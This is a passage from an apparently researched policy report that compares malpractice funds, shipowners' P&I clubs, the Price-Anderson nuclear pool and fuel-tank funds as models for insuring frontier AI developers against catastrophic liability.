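Some doctors' premiums rose sharply. One Californian obstetrician's went from $6,000 in 1975 to $36,000 in 1976. The Congressional Research Service's *Medical Malpractice Insurance* describes reports of doctors retiring or moving and of hospitals sending patients elsewhere when premiums jumped again in the early 2000s.

In *Medical Malpractice* (2003), the US General Accounting Office investigated such reports in five states and confirmed that some places, often rural, had lost emergency surgery or maternity services. But it found that many of the other reports were unsubstantiated or described changes that hadn't widely affected patients' access to care. *The Effect of Malpractice Liability on the Delivery of Health Care* (Baicker and Chandra, 2005) found that rising malpractice costs didn't seem to reduce the total number of doctors but may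 have reduced the number in rural areas.

One likely reason is that most doctors could afford the premiums. In 1970, malpractice insurance cost a physician in the second class 1.8% of income and a surgeon in the fourth class 4.2%. Robinson points out that these figures may overstate the burden, because doctors could pass some of the cost on to patients and health insurers. But they are national averages, so they don't show cases like the Californian obstetrician's.

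Few doctors went without insurance, although most states allowed it. Sloan explains that doctors tend to have substantial personal assets and don't want to risk losing a career's earnings in one lawsuit. Hospitals can also refuse to work with uninsured doctors. Doctors facing steep premiums were more likely to give up risky procedures, move or retire.

### State funds for the largest claims

By early 2003, 11 states had created patient compensation funds, which pay the part of a claim that exceeds a doctor's ordinary policy. Suppose the policy pays the first $200,000 and the fund pays up to $1 million more. If a patient wins $1.5 million, the insurer pays $200,000, the fund pays $1 million, and the doctor owes the remaining $300,000.

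Doctors and hospitals usually finance these funds through a surcharge on their ordinary premiums. Early surcharges were 10% to 20%, and in some years there were none. By the early 1980s they had risen to 25% and then 50%, and some exceeded 100%.

The surcharges rose partly because many funds collected only enough for the current year's bills. If such a fund takes on $10 million of claims each year and pays them five years later, it has no claims to pay in its first five years, so it collects nothing. In the sixth year it must collect $10 million, and at the end of that year it still owes $50 million for accidents in years two through six. A doctor who retires after the fifth year has paid nothing, while new doctors pay for accidents that happened before they joined.

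Florida's fund offered unlimited cover above $100,000 per claim. It charged too little, closed in 1983 and ended up in court with its own members over more than $100 million in extra contributions. If a pool relies on retrospective premiums, its members may likewise refuse to pay when victims need the money.

Where membership is voluntary, low-risk doctors can leave once the surcharge rises. Compulsory membership keeps them in, but it can create a large cross-subsidy. Pennsylvania's nursing homes complained that they had paid $41.5 million into the state's fund between 1976 and mid-2001, while the fund had paid only $2.7 million in claims against them.

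These funds also weaken insurers' incentive to contest large claims. In the $900,000 case, the insurer might reduce the award to $500,000 by spending another $50,000 on the defence. It would still owe $200,000, so the fund would receive the whole saving. Private reinsurers discourage insurers from under-defending claims by charging more to those with poor records, but the state funds didn't. Sloan still finds a convincing case for public cover of the largest claims and blames the problems on how states designed and ran their funds.

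### How far AI developers resemble doctors

Malpractice insurers have far more policyholders to learn from than an AI pool would. If 50,000 doctors each have a 2% chance of a claim per year, their insurer can expect about 1,000 claims a year. The five developers in the earlier example would produce about one claim every 20 years. Insurers could group smaller AI companies by product, much as they group doctors by specialty, but there are too few frontier developers for that.

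Even a long record doesn't make malpractice costs easy to predict. MCIC's *Affordability and Availability of Medical Professional Liability Insurance Public Hearing* reports that the number of payments for claims against American physicians has fallen sharply over the past three decades, while their average cost has risen. Sloan notes that one court ruling or widely reported verdict can affect many claims at once. Products built on the same AI model can also all repeat the same mistake, whereas surgeons don't all repeat a colleague's.

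Possible AI losses are also much larger than malpractice losses. South Carolina's association normally pays no more than $1 million per claim, and the state has allowed up to 16 years to clear a deficit of about $100 million. Even in a market with nearly $17 billion in yearly premiums, a 6% levy would take ten years to recover a $10 billion AI loss. Trout would use the threat of a joint underwriting association to push frontier developers into forming a mutual, but an association large enough to cover such a loss would need contributions from well beyond today's AI insurers.

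Most doctors kept working and stayed insured, but that is weak evidence of what the riskiest developer would do. The surgeon paid about 4% of income for cover, while the riskiest firm in the three-developer example faced a fair premium higher than its business was worth.

States can also stop a dangerous doctor without relying on the price of insurance. South Carolina requires malpractice insurers to report every final judgment and settlement to the doctor's licensing board, which can use that record to decide whether the doctor should keep practising. American AI developers need no comparable licence, so a last-resort pool could insure a dangerous developer that no regulator had the power to stop.

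## Shipowners' liability clubs and the ships outside them

Most of the world's large ships get their liability insurance from clubs, which are mutuals owned by shipowners. These grew out of hull clubs, an older kind that lost many of its best members. British owners of coal and fishing ships formed hull clubs in the late eighteenth century to pay members whose ships were sunk or damaged. Pearson and Doe (2015) trace their history in *Organizational Choice in UK Marine Insurance*. The club in South Shields refused badly built ships, inspected the rest every year and expelled owners who didn't make repairs in time. In 1809, a similar club in London put its members' costs at about 5 guineas per £100 of cover, compared with 9 guineas at Lloyd's, the London market where individual underwriters sold insurance.

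The hull clubs stayed small because their committees relied on local knowledge. After Parliament opened the market to new insurance companies in 1824, those companies and Lloyd's took the newer ships. Many clubs were left with the older ones, and some closed. Inspections didn't protect the clubs from adverse selection once the owners of better ships could insure elsewhere.

### Liabilities that ordinary insurers left out

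Hull insurance paid only part of what an owner might owe to other people. London insurers typically covered three-quarters of an owner's liability for a collision and left the rest with the owner, presumably to encourage care, according to Gard's *Protection and Indemnity (P&I) cover*. UK P&I Club's *Self starters* explains that owners also couldn't legally insure a ship for more than its value, even if their total losses from a collision exceeded it. Collisions became more common as steamships replaced sailing ships.

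New laws added to these liabilities. From 1846, the families of people killed by careless navigation could sue the shipowner, and from 1847 harbour authorities could recover the cost of damage to their docks. Neither ordinary insurers nor the hull clubs covered these claims, according to Shipowners' Club's *Our history*. West P&I's *150th Anniversary* says Lloyd's and other insurers thought liability claims too volatile.

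Hull club managers set up the first liability club in 1855. Members of the new clubs shared claims in proportion to their ships' tonnage. Historians disagree about the founders' main aim. Imaizumi, drawing on a 1957 study, rejects the usual explanation that the first clubs existed to cover the quarter of collision damage that hull insurance left uncovered.

In 1899, six British clubs agreed to share their largest claims. That arrangement grew into the International Group of P&I Clubs. P&I stands for protection and indemnity, the traditional term for shipowners' liability cover. The group's 12 clubs insure about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to Intelligent Insurer's *International Group signs off reinsurance cover for 2026/27* (2025).

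### Paying before and after the claims arrive

At the start of each insurance year, a club estimates the money it will need and charges each owner a share, known as an advance call. It can ask for more through a supplementary call, typically three years later, once it knows that year's claims, costs and investment income. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12 April 1999* (1999), a competition ruling on the clubs, describes this system. If an owner has paid $100,000 and the club needs 20% more, the owner owes another $20,000.

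An owner can't escape these retrospective premiums by leaving its club. It must either give the club a bank guarantee or pay a release call, a fixed sum that ends its liability for most later calls. West P&I set its release call for 2024/25 at 15% of the estimated total call, so an owner whose estimated total call was $100,000 could settle for $15,000. A club can therefore secure the money before the member leaves, whereas Florida's fund for doctors had to fight its members in court for extra contributions.

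Clubs can also raise the next year's premiums for all members. The Shipowners' Club, which aims to break even, raised premiums by 5% for 2026 because claims were higher than budgeted, according to *Renewal 2026 2027*.

### Following a $500 million claim

Suppose a container ship hits a bridge and its owner owes $500 million. A ship brought down a bridge in Baltimore in 2024, and the International Group of P&I Clubs' *Reinsurance contract (GXL) structure for 2025/26 finalised* (2024) mentions that accident in explaining a costly year for the pool. The table applies the 2026/27 arrangements, published by the UK P&I Club (2025), to the $500 million claim and assumes no other claim has reached the reinsurance that year.

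| Part of the claim | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | The owner's club | $10 million |
| $10 million to $100 million | All 12 clubs, through the pool | $90 million |
| $100 million to $500 million | Hydra, a captive that the clubs own | $103.6 million |
| | Reinsurers in the open market | $186.4 million |
| | Reinsurers with private contracts | $110 million |

Hydra also reinsures the clubs' pool contributions above $30 million. The International Group of P&I Clubs explains that Hydra keeps each club's money in a separate account, so one club's losses can't use up another's funds. If the owner's club had a 10% share of both the pool and Hydra, it would bear about $29 million of the $500 million.

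The clubs use experience rating to split pool claims, so each club's share depends on its claims record as well as its size. Under the formula in force in 1999, a club's share was the average of its shares of past claims, tonnage and calls. A club with 12% of the claims, 15% of the tonnage and 18% of the calls would have paid 15%. The formula also adjusted for whether a club had previously taken more out of the pool than it had put in.

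Reinsurance for a single accident now goes up to $3.35 billion, $250 million more than in 2025/26. Above that, the clubs would make an overspill call on all their members. Marsh's *The Pooling Agreement* puts the theoretical maximum at $8.9 billion for 2025/26. No claim had reached this level by 1999.

The 1999 rules capped what each owner could owe for an overspill claim at 2.5% of a liability limit that an international treaty sets for the owner's ship. An owner whose ship had a $20 million limit would have owed at most $500,000. Clubs could also reduce their contributions by whatever they couldn't economically recover from members. Victims therefore can't count on receiving the maximum, especially if many owners are short of money when the accident happens.

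Cover for some harms has lower limits. Skuld's *Renewal Update II* (2025) gives a limit of $3 billion for passengers and crew combined and $1 billion for oil pollution, so the clubs would never make an overspill call for an oil spill.

### What a careless owner pays

The clubs' shared rules are meant to limit cross-subsidies between members. Under the International Group of P&I Clubs' *International Group Agreement 2023* (2023), a reasonable premium should include the expected cost of claims below $10 million, based on the operator's own record and the ship's type, trading pattern, crew and flag. It should also include the cost of pool claims and reinsurance.

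Reinsurance prices depend on the type of ship. In 2026/27, owners pay about $0.58 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's size) for dry cargo ships, $1.02 for container ships and $3.15 for passenger ships. The container rate rose by 15% because of recent losses. In the 1990s, tankers caused about 80% of the claims that reached the reinsurers, and their rates were much higher. The rate for tankers carrying heavier oils is now almost exactly the same as the rate for dry cargo ships.

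Within each type, however, careful and careless owners pay the same rate for reinsurance. Suppose two owners each have ten dry cargo ships totaling 500,000 gross tons, and that the club charges for pool claims by tonnage. All the figures except the reinsurance rate are invented.

| Yearly cost | Careful owner | Careless owner |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims below $10 million | $400,000 | $1,200,000 |
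| Pool claims | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Reinsurance | $288,000 | $288,000 |
| Total, before the club's expenses | $838,000 | $1,638,000 |

The careless owner expects three times as many small claims but pays only about twice as much overall. If it is also three times as likely to cause a disaster, other owners pay part of that cost. This matters less in shipping than it might elsewhere, because 82% of the clubs' claims by value between 1985 and 1995 fell entirely on the owner's own club. But a frontier AI developer's worst losses would fall mostly in the kind of layers that the clubs price by ship type.

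Clubs also rely on inspections. The Steamship Mutual, founded in 1909, had committee members examine the ships involved in claims. In *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, which uses the clubs as a model for AI pools, Afroze (2026) writes that members must meet safety requirements and keep their crews trained, and that a club can charge more or refuse to cover those that don't.

If a ship's current club won't quote any premium, another club can still insure it and set its own price. How cautious the second club is depends on its $10 million share of each claim and its record in the pool.

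### Why clubs can't freely undercut each other

A club that wants to insure a ship covered by another club must first ask for the operator's record. If the operator won't let the old club share it, the new club can't accept the ship. An owner therefore can't hide a bad record by switching clubs, as a developer might by switching insurers if AI insurers didn't share their claims files.

The new club can charge less than the old one only if it signs a binding deal by 30 September for cover starting the following 20 February. Even then, its price mustn't be unreasonably low. After that deadline, it generally has to match the old club's price for the first year, unless a committee finds that price unreasonably high. The rule leaves out administrative costs, so an efficient club can still charge less.

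A club that breaks these rules loses most of its shared protection for that ship for two years. It gets nothing from the ordinary pool and can claim reinsurance only above $150 million. In the bridge accident, it would have to pay the first $150 million itself.

The twelve clubs share customer records and limit price cuts, which makes them look a lot like a cartel. Greek shipowners complained to the European Commission in 1983. In 1985, the Commission exempted the clubs' agreement from competition law for ten years, after the clubs had added the September deadline as a way to compete. By 1997, only one ship transfer had successfully used the deadline, and the Commission objected again. It also objected that every club had to offer $18 billion of cover, although many owners wanted less.

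The clubs then cut the shared amount to $4.25 billion and allowed competition on administrative costs, and the Commission granted another ten-year exemption in 1999. Brokers and reinsurers had told the Commission that a group with 30% of world tonnage could get reinsurance of up to $1.5 billion, and one with 45% could get $2 billion. Cover above $3 billion required more than half the world's ships. Only one pool could therefore offer that much cover, so the clubs weren't suppressing a viable rival.

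The Commission also asked about a club that excluded tankers and passenger ships, which had caused the largest claims. Reinsurers would have offered it no more cover than they would have offered a club that accepted every type of ship. The size of the pool mattered more than excluding its riskiest members.

This probably explains why the liability clubs kept the good ships that the old hull clubs had lost. Owners of safer ships may pay part of other owners' costs, but they can't buy billions of dollars of cover from a smaller group. Price limits help too, because no club would share claims with a rival that used the shared protection to sell cheaper policies. The Commission accepted this argument for claims that the clubs share. It found that the limits went further than necessary for claims below each club's retention, which was then $5 million. It still exempted the limits, because separating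 the two parts of a premium would have been unworkable.

The exemption expired in 2009, and the clubs couldn't apply for another because the law had changed. Agreements now have to satisfy the legal test without advance approval, as Standard Club's *Group's Submission to the European Commission* (2011) explains. In 2010 the Commission opened a new investigation into the price rules, release calls and outside insurers' access to the clubs' reinsurance. It closed the case two years later because the evidence was "not sufficiently conclusive", according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2012), but it did not declare the agreement lawful.

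### Who insures the other tenth

In 1999, small independent mutuals and commercial insurers covered some of the remaining ships, and the others had no liability insurance. The independents mostly covered coastal, fishing and dry cargo vessels, normally for no more than $500 million. A financially sound outside insurer could buy reinsurance from a club if it offered similar cover and paid a fair share of the pool's costs. Russian companies now insure some of the ships outside the clubs. Ingosstrakh, for example, has covered tankers belonging to Sovcomflot, Russia's largest shipping company.

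Treaties require insurance for several kinds of harm. They apply to ships that fly the flags of participating countries or use those countries' ports.

| Treaty | Ships that must have cover | Harm covered |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Liability Convention (1992) | Ships carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil in bulk | Pollution from persistent oil, such as crude |
| Athens Convention (2002) | Ships licensed for more than 12 passengers | Passengers' deaths and injuries |
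| Bunkers Convention (2001) | Ships over 1,000 gross tons | Pollution from the ship's own fuel |
| Nairobi Convention (2007) | Ships of 300 gross tons or more | Removing dangerous wrecks |

These treaties let victims claim directly from the insurer. Without that right, a club usually only has to reimburse an owner that has already paid its victims. If the owner goes bankrupt first, the club may owe nothing, as the House of Lords confirmed in *The Fanti and The Padre Island* (1990). Under the treaties, an insurer also generally can't refuse to pay a victim because the owner broke the terms of its policy. A similar rule would help the victims in the earlier Quickpay example, where the company's insurer could refuse to pay because the company had switched off a safety check.

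The required amounts can be far smaller than the damage. The Civil Liability Convention limits cover for even the largest tanker to roughly $125 million. An international fund financed by companies that receive oil by sea raises total compensation to about $280 million. A further fund raises it to about $1 billion in member countries, including most of those around the Baltic. *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure* (Kaca and Pastucha, 2026) cites an estimate that cleaning up a typical spill from a poorly regulated tanker costs $859 million in Europe and $1.6 billion in Southeast Asia.

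The funds can pay even if the tanker has no insurance. In that case, oil companies cover the owner's share, much as New Jersey's car insurers paid for uninsured drivers. But the funds don't cover every harm, and a coastal state may still have to pay to rescue a crew or remove a wreck.

### Tankers with doubtful papers

Russia exports much of its oil on a shadow fleet of about 700 ageing tankers, many with hidden owners and poor insurance. Western sanctions allow insurers to cover Russian oil shipments only if the oil sells at or below a set price. Many of these tankers are outside the clubs because of sanctions, so they provide little evidence of whether risk-based premiums drive dangerous ships away. They do show what can happen when ships trade without reliable cover. The International Maritime Organization's definition of a shadow fleet, quoted by Recorded Future (2026), also includes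 ships that operate illegally to avoid insurance costs.

Most of these tankers can produce insurance papers. Estonia asked for proof 1,033 times from June 2024 and received 957 responses, according to *Validity of shadow vessels' insurance documents remains uncertain*. Finland challenged 1,200 ships from December 2024, and about 95% supplied documents, according to Lloyd's List's *More than 90% of shadow fleet ships are producing insurance certificates*. But India Seatrade News cites S&P Global data in which more than 800 of about 1,000 sanctioned ships had no confirmed insurance. The figures cover different groups of ships, and an unconfirmed policy may still be real, but a certificate doesn't prove that an insurer will pay.

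The tanker Andromeda Star collided with a cargo ship off Denmark in March 2024. Danish officials had been shown papers from Gard, one of the largest clubs, but Gard said it wasn't insuring the tanker at the time, according to gCaptain's *Shadow Fleet Oil Tanker That Crashed Had Void Western Insurance*. In 2025, Norwegian police were investigating a company called Romarine over allegedly fake insurance documents for shadow fleet ships, according to Duane Morris' *Norway* (2025).

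In April 2026, Insurance Journal reported that the sanctioned tanker Paz had a certificate from "Seaguard P&I" in Germany. Ukrainian intelligence said the company didn't exist and its address was a block of flats. Bloomberg saw the documents but couldn't definitively confirm these claims.

Kaca and Pastucha list 25 reported incidents involving the fleet between 2022 and March 2026, and say most of the ships weren't adequately insured. In January 2025, the Eventin lost power off Germany with about 100,000 tonnes of oil on board and had to be rescued. In November 2025, the Mersin began flooding off Senegal after an unexplained explosion, and the Senegalese authorities stepped in to prevent a spill. The list doesn't prove that missing insurance makes ships more dangerous, because several of the listed explosions may have been attacks and nobody has a complete enough record to compare this fleet's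 accident rate with other ships'.

The case of the tanker Pablo shows how victims can be left with no one to compensate them. The ship was 27 years old and had once been due for scrap when it exploded off Malaysia in May 2023, killing three of its crew. It had no valid insurance, and its owner was a shell company that nobody could reach. Oil that may have come from the wreck washed up in Indonesia. The ship drifted for eight months before it was towed away for scrap. The damage could have been far worse if it had been full.

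Coastal states have limited power to stop such ships. They can require insurance from a tanker that enters their ports, but a tanker sailing from Russia to India can pass through the Baltic without entering one. The law of the sea restricts coastal states' right to detain a passing ship, although they have more freedom if it has no genuine flag. European countries detained more than a dozen tankers in 2025 and 2026. Kaca and Pastucha also recommend a list of authorised insurers for ships in European waters, which would let officials reject papers from an unknown company without first proving that they are fake.

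## The compulsory pool for nuclear power plants

An American company can't legally run a nuclear power plant without proof that it can pay for an accident, whereas a tanker owner without real insurance can often keep sailing. Congress created the nuclear rule in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now also makes every large reactor's operator help pay for a serious accident at anyone else's plant.

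### What the 1957 Act traded

In the 1950s, power companies were wary of building reactors because a single accident could ruin them, and insurers couldn't offer enough cover to reassure them. The most that insurers had ever made available to another American industry was $15 million, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Insurers had no accident records to help them set a price. They would also have few reactors to insure, so one bad accident could cost far more than they collected in premiums.

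In 1956, insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), that offered policies of up to $60 million. Its members voluntarily share the premiums and losses on each policy, unlike the insurers that states forced to cover doctors.

The Price-Anderson Act required operators of large reactors to buy as much cover as private insurers would sell on reasonable terms. In return, it added $500 million of public money and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million. Victims lost any claim above the cap but gained a fund that didn't depend on the operator's wealth.

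The system also concentrates the cost of an accident on the operator's insurance. If a faulty valve causes a radioactive leak, the operator's policy covers the valve's manufacturer as well. Otherwise, every supplier would need its own nuclear policy, and insurers would have to divide their limited capacity among those policies. After a severe accident, operators and insurers give up most of their usual legal defences. A family living nearby has to show that the release caused its loss, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

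In 1975, Congress began replacing the public money with retrospective premiums from operators. The fund grew as more reactors opened. By November 1982, 80 large reactors had licences, and private insurance plus the operators' promised payments exceeded the original $560 million. The public indemnity for large reactors then ended, except in unusual cases.

### What one operator owes for another's accident

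Operators now buy $500 million of liability cover for each site, and ANI is the only pool that sells it, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025). If the damage is greater, operators pay an equal share of the rest for each reactor, up to about $158 million per reactor. If that still isn't enough, they may owe another 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor.

With 95 reactors in the pool, the two layers provide about $16.3 billion. If damages exceed that amount, Congress has committed to consider further relief, but no fund has been set aside for it. Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a homeowner near a plant can't rely on them for compensation.

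The table shows what a company with ten reactors would owe after an accident at somebody else's plant.

| Damage | ANI pays | Share for each reactor | Bill for the ten-reactor company | Left for Congress to consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $500 million | $47 million | $474 million | none |
| $15 billion | $500 million | $153 million | $1.53 billion | none |
| $20 billion | $500 million | $166 million | $1.66 billion | $3.7 billion |
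| $200 billion | $500 million | $166 million | $1.66 billion | $184 billion |

The last row is about the size of the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which caused more than $200 billion of damage.

Operators don't have to pay all at once. In 2020, they could owe at most $20.5 million per reactor per year for one accident. If that limit has risen in line with the maximum premium, it is now about $24.7 million, so the ten-reactor company would take seven years to pay its $1.66 billion.

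The second layer also depends on operators staying solvent. The layer's master policy, reproduced in the eCFR (an online edition of federal regulations), pays out only the premiums that ANI receives, plus a limited sum to cover defaults. Arceneaux and colleagues put that sum at $30 million for one accident, and ANI can reclaim it with interest. If the ten-reactor company went bankrupt before paying anything, $30 million would replace less than 2% of its contribution.

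This risk is greater when a plant belongs to a separate company with few other assets. *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report by the GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the insurance rules for plants owned by limited liability companies. The NRC's *Part 140—Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* includes a section on operators' guarantees that they will pay these deferred premiums. A shipowners' club can likewise demand a bank guarantee from a departing member.

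Nearly all the growth in cover since 1957 has come from the operators' promises. Adjusted for inflation, the original $60 million policy was worth $546 million in 2019, more than the $450 million that ANI then offered. But ANI's members have become more willing to keep the risk themselves. They kept 31% of it in 1998 and 66% in 2019, and passed the rest to reinsurers.

### Risk-based below $500 million, flat above it

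American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) bases each plant's premium on the reactor's type, size, location, containment and operating history. Size and location usually matter most, so a well-run plant near a city may pay more than a badly run one in the countryside. ANI's engineers inspect the sites to gather information for pricing and to recommend safety improvements, as its *Engineering for Safety* explains.

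ANI also compares each reactor's record with the other reactors' records and applies a discount or surcharge. Trout reports that ANI's engineering surcharges correlate with the NRC's findings and with a safety index from the industry's own inspectors. This suggests that ANI can tell better plants from worse ones even though it has very few accidents to learn from.

The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, but much of that may be refunded. ANI puts about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve, then refunds part of it ten years later if the whole industry's claims have been low. In 2018, it returned 92% of the reserve payments from 2008. At that rate, the site's owner would get back about $760,000, without interest. This is experience rating for the industry as a whole, so high claims at one plant reduce every owner's refund.

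ANI's overall prices may have reflected the risk of an accident more accurately than the government's forecasts did. Trout describes a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation, whereas a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer. Premiums also cover expenses and include a margin for uncertainty, so insurers may have expected such damage less often than the 1981 study inferred.

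In the second layer, ANI charges every reactor the same small fee, $30,000 in 2019. After an accident, all large reactors share the excess equally (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so the reactor that caused the accident owes no more than each of the other 94.

Suppose that 94 reactors each have a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of a $10 billion accident, and that one other reactor has a 1-in-10,000 chance. If one of them had such an accident, the second layer would pay $9.5 billion of the damage.

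| Yearly figures for the second layer | Each of the 94 safer reactors | The riskiest reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage it causes | $95,000 | $950,000 |
| Expected retrospective premium | $104,000 | $104,000 |
| Cross-subsidy | pays $9,000 | receives $846,000 |

No operator would close a reactor because of $9,000 a year, and none can leave the pool while running one. A flat price is therefore easy to sustain, but it does almost nothing to reward safety. If the owner of the riskiest reactor halved the chance of an accident there, the pool's expected losses would fall by $475,000 a year, but the owner's share of them would fall by only $5,000.

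Even ANI's risk-based premium is small compared with what a reactor can earn. In *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, Taylor and Wolak (2012) note that electricity in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011, while reactors cost about $15 per megawatt-hour to run. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would earn enough in 22 minutes to pay a $1.1 million premium. They warn that such prices could tempt an owner to keep running a plant it would otherwise shut down for safety reasons.

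### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Operators don't have to insure against damage above the cap. Critics see this as a subsidy, because the public bears that risk. *Nuclear Power* (2026), a paper from the free-market research institute AIER, argues that markets should determine both insurance and safety, without government incentives.

One way to measure the subsidy is to calculate the expected damage above the cap:

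yearly subsidy per reactor = yearly chance of the accident × damage above the cap

For a $200 billion accident, the damage above the cap is about $184 billion. The result then depends almost entirely on how likely the accident is.

| Yearly chance for each reactor | Subsidy per reactor | Subsidy for 95 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $184,000 | $17 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1.8 million | $175 million |
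| 1 in 20,000 | $9.2 million | $873 million |

An average American reactor would earn roughly $400 million a year if it sold its electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour, so even the largest of these subsidies is about 2% of its revenue. That 2% is probably too high, because most accidents that damage a reactor's core would cause far less than $200 billion of harm. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the worst in American history, cost the insurance pools about $71 million in claims and legal expenses. But if core damage happened once in 400 reactor-years, and one such accident in 50 were as costly as Fukushima, the 1-in-20,000 figure would be right.

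The subsidy looks much larger if it includes the cost of capital. A fund that held $184 billion in case of an accident would cost $9.2 billion a year at the 5% rate used for the ten-member AI pool. That is $97 million per reactor, or almost a quarter of its revenue. Reinsurers could cover the risk for less, but would probably still charge more than the expected loss. Researchers have disagreed about what to count as a subsidy and how to calculate it. Horst's doctoral dissertation, *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, set out to correct earlier work on both the definition and the size of the subsidy.

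Arceneaux and colleagues reply that the Act has cost the public a negligible amount. From 1957 to 2018, ANI's policies paid about $522 million in claims and expenses, and the federal indemnity for large reactors has been largely gone since 1982. This record is good evidence about ordinary claims, but it isn't enough to determine how much the cap is worth, because the United States hasn't had an accident on the scale of Fukushima.

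A better reply is that a large enough accident would cause more damage than an operator could pay for anyway, as Trout points out in recommending a similar cap for frontier AI. If an operator has $5 billion in assets and a $500 million policy, its victims can collect at most $5.5 billion under ordinary liability. Under the Act they can collect about $16.3 billion, because the operator's competitors have to contribute.

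The cap costs victims money if the operator, or a supplier they could otherwise sue, has far more than $16.3 billion. The cap is a subsidy, but abolishing the whole system would probably leave victims of most operators worse off.

### The property mutual and the industry's inspectors

ANI's liability policy doesn't pay to clean up the plant itself. The cleanup at Three Mile Island took about 12 years and cost $973 million, almost 14 times as much as the liability claims and legal costs. The NRC then began requiring on-site property insurance so that money is available to stabilise and decontaminate the reactor after an accident. Each site must now have at least $1.06 billion of this insurance.

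Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by power companies, sells this cover. NEIL's forerunner dates from 1973, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*. NEIL also reinsured 27% of ANI's liability cover in 2019, so power companies share in each other's liability losses before they owe retrospective premiums.

NEIL's members must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO's inspectors examine each plant's equipment, staff, procedures and management. It then grades the plants from one to five and shows the results to all the companies' chief executives at a private annual meeting, a practice one of them called "management by embarrassment".

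INPO used to send its full inspection reports to the whole industry. Executives worried about the consequences of frank criticism, so the inspectors softened their language. INPO now sends each report only to the plant's owner, which has made discussions more candid but gives outsiders less information. An insurer that relied on published reports might not learn which plant was the worst.

Power companies had a reason to accept this scrutiny that had little to do with premiums. They feared that another accident would turn the public against every nuclear plant. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," the head of Detroit Edison told other executives at the time.

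Nuclear plants became more reliable. Their average output rose from less than 50% of capacity in the early 1970s to almost 91% in 2010. The risk of an unplanned shutdown also fell after Three Mile Island, and it fell most at the plants where it had been highest. Taylor and Wolak give INPO much of the credit, but they also cite stricter regulation, mergers and new financial incentives to keep plants running. Nobody has isolated the effect of insurance. Some improvement at the worst plants would be likely even without reform, because extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

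### What happens to the worst operator

There seems to be no public record of ANI refusing to insure a licensed power reactor, or of NEIL expelling an operator. After Three Mile Island, ANI raised its prices only modestly and increased its limit from $140 million to $160 million. ANI could still put pressure on an operator after a claim, because each site's policy has a single lifetime limit that claims use up, and ANI can decide whether to restore it. It has generally agreed to do so.

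The closest thing to a penalty involved Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in the 1980s. INPO found that managers weren't enforcing proper standards, and an inspection a year later found serious problems again. INPO's president wrote the company's chief executive a stern letter and met him privately, but the results of the next inspection were still bad.

INPO then set up an industry panel, which harshly criticised the company's senior managers. Trout adds that INPO shared its ignored warnings with the company's board and the NRC. The board pushed the top managers into early retirement. Their successors made the changes INPO wanted, and the plant became safer and more reliable. The operator kept its place in the system throughout.

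If ANI refused to insure an operator, the operator could try to show that it had enough money of its own. NRC rules allow this in principle, but every operator currently uses ANI. An operator that couldn't prove its ability to pay either way would violate the conditions for running a reactor. INPO can press an owner to shut down a plant, but only the NRC can order a shutdown. The owner can't avoid the order by moving the plant to another country, as a shipowner might by changing a tanker's flag.

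People the operator has already harmed remain covered after the plant closes. ANI's policy normally continues until the owner has finished dismantling the plant, and longer if used fuel remains on the site.

All this depends on the NRC being willing to act. Taylor and Wolak worry that wealthy owners can have too much influence over regulators, and neither ANI's surcharges nor the flat retrospective premium would stop a profitable but dangerous reactor from running.

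Closing a reactor also shrinks the fund once the NRC releases its owner from the pool. Losing one of 95 equal contributions removes about $166 million, or 1% of the total cover. If five frontier AI developers had a similar pool, closing the most dangerous one would remove a fifth of the retrospective premiums.

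## Public schemes for fuel tanks, floods and terrorism

In 1995, Michigan replaced its flat-price public fund for leaks from underground fuel tanks with private insurance priced by risk, while two neighbouring states kept their funds. Comparing these states is the closest thing to an experiment on whether accurate prices prevent accidents. Most of the tanks were at petrol stations. Before 1990, nearly all the tanks were single-walled steel, which rusts, and leaking fuel can force a town to close its wells.

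A large leak can cost more to clean up than a small station will ever earn, so many owners were judgment-proof. Fines can't fully deter firms that can escape them through bankruptcy, but Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that insurance can still work.

In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered tank owners to show that they could pay for leaks. A petrol station typically needed $1 million of cover. Few insurers wanted the business. Two companies covered about 15% of the country's tanks and at least six others had withdrawn, according to GAO's *Availability of Insurance for Petroleum Underground Storage Tanks*. Station owners warned that many of them would have to close, so many states set up public funds. Owners typically paid $100 a year per tank, whether it was a rusting 30-year-old tank or a new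 one with double walls, and a fuel tax of about one cent a gallon covered most of the cost.

### Michigan's switch to private insurance

By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to find private cover. The table shows what three insurers charged in 1997 for a typical system of three tanks.

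| System | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fibreglass tanks | $1,350 | $825 | $1,320 |
| Bare steel from 1985, with protection against rust | $3,500 | $1,500 | $2,563 |
| Bare steel from 1975, without protection | Refused | $3,800 | $5,610 |

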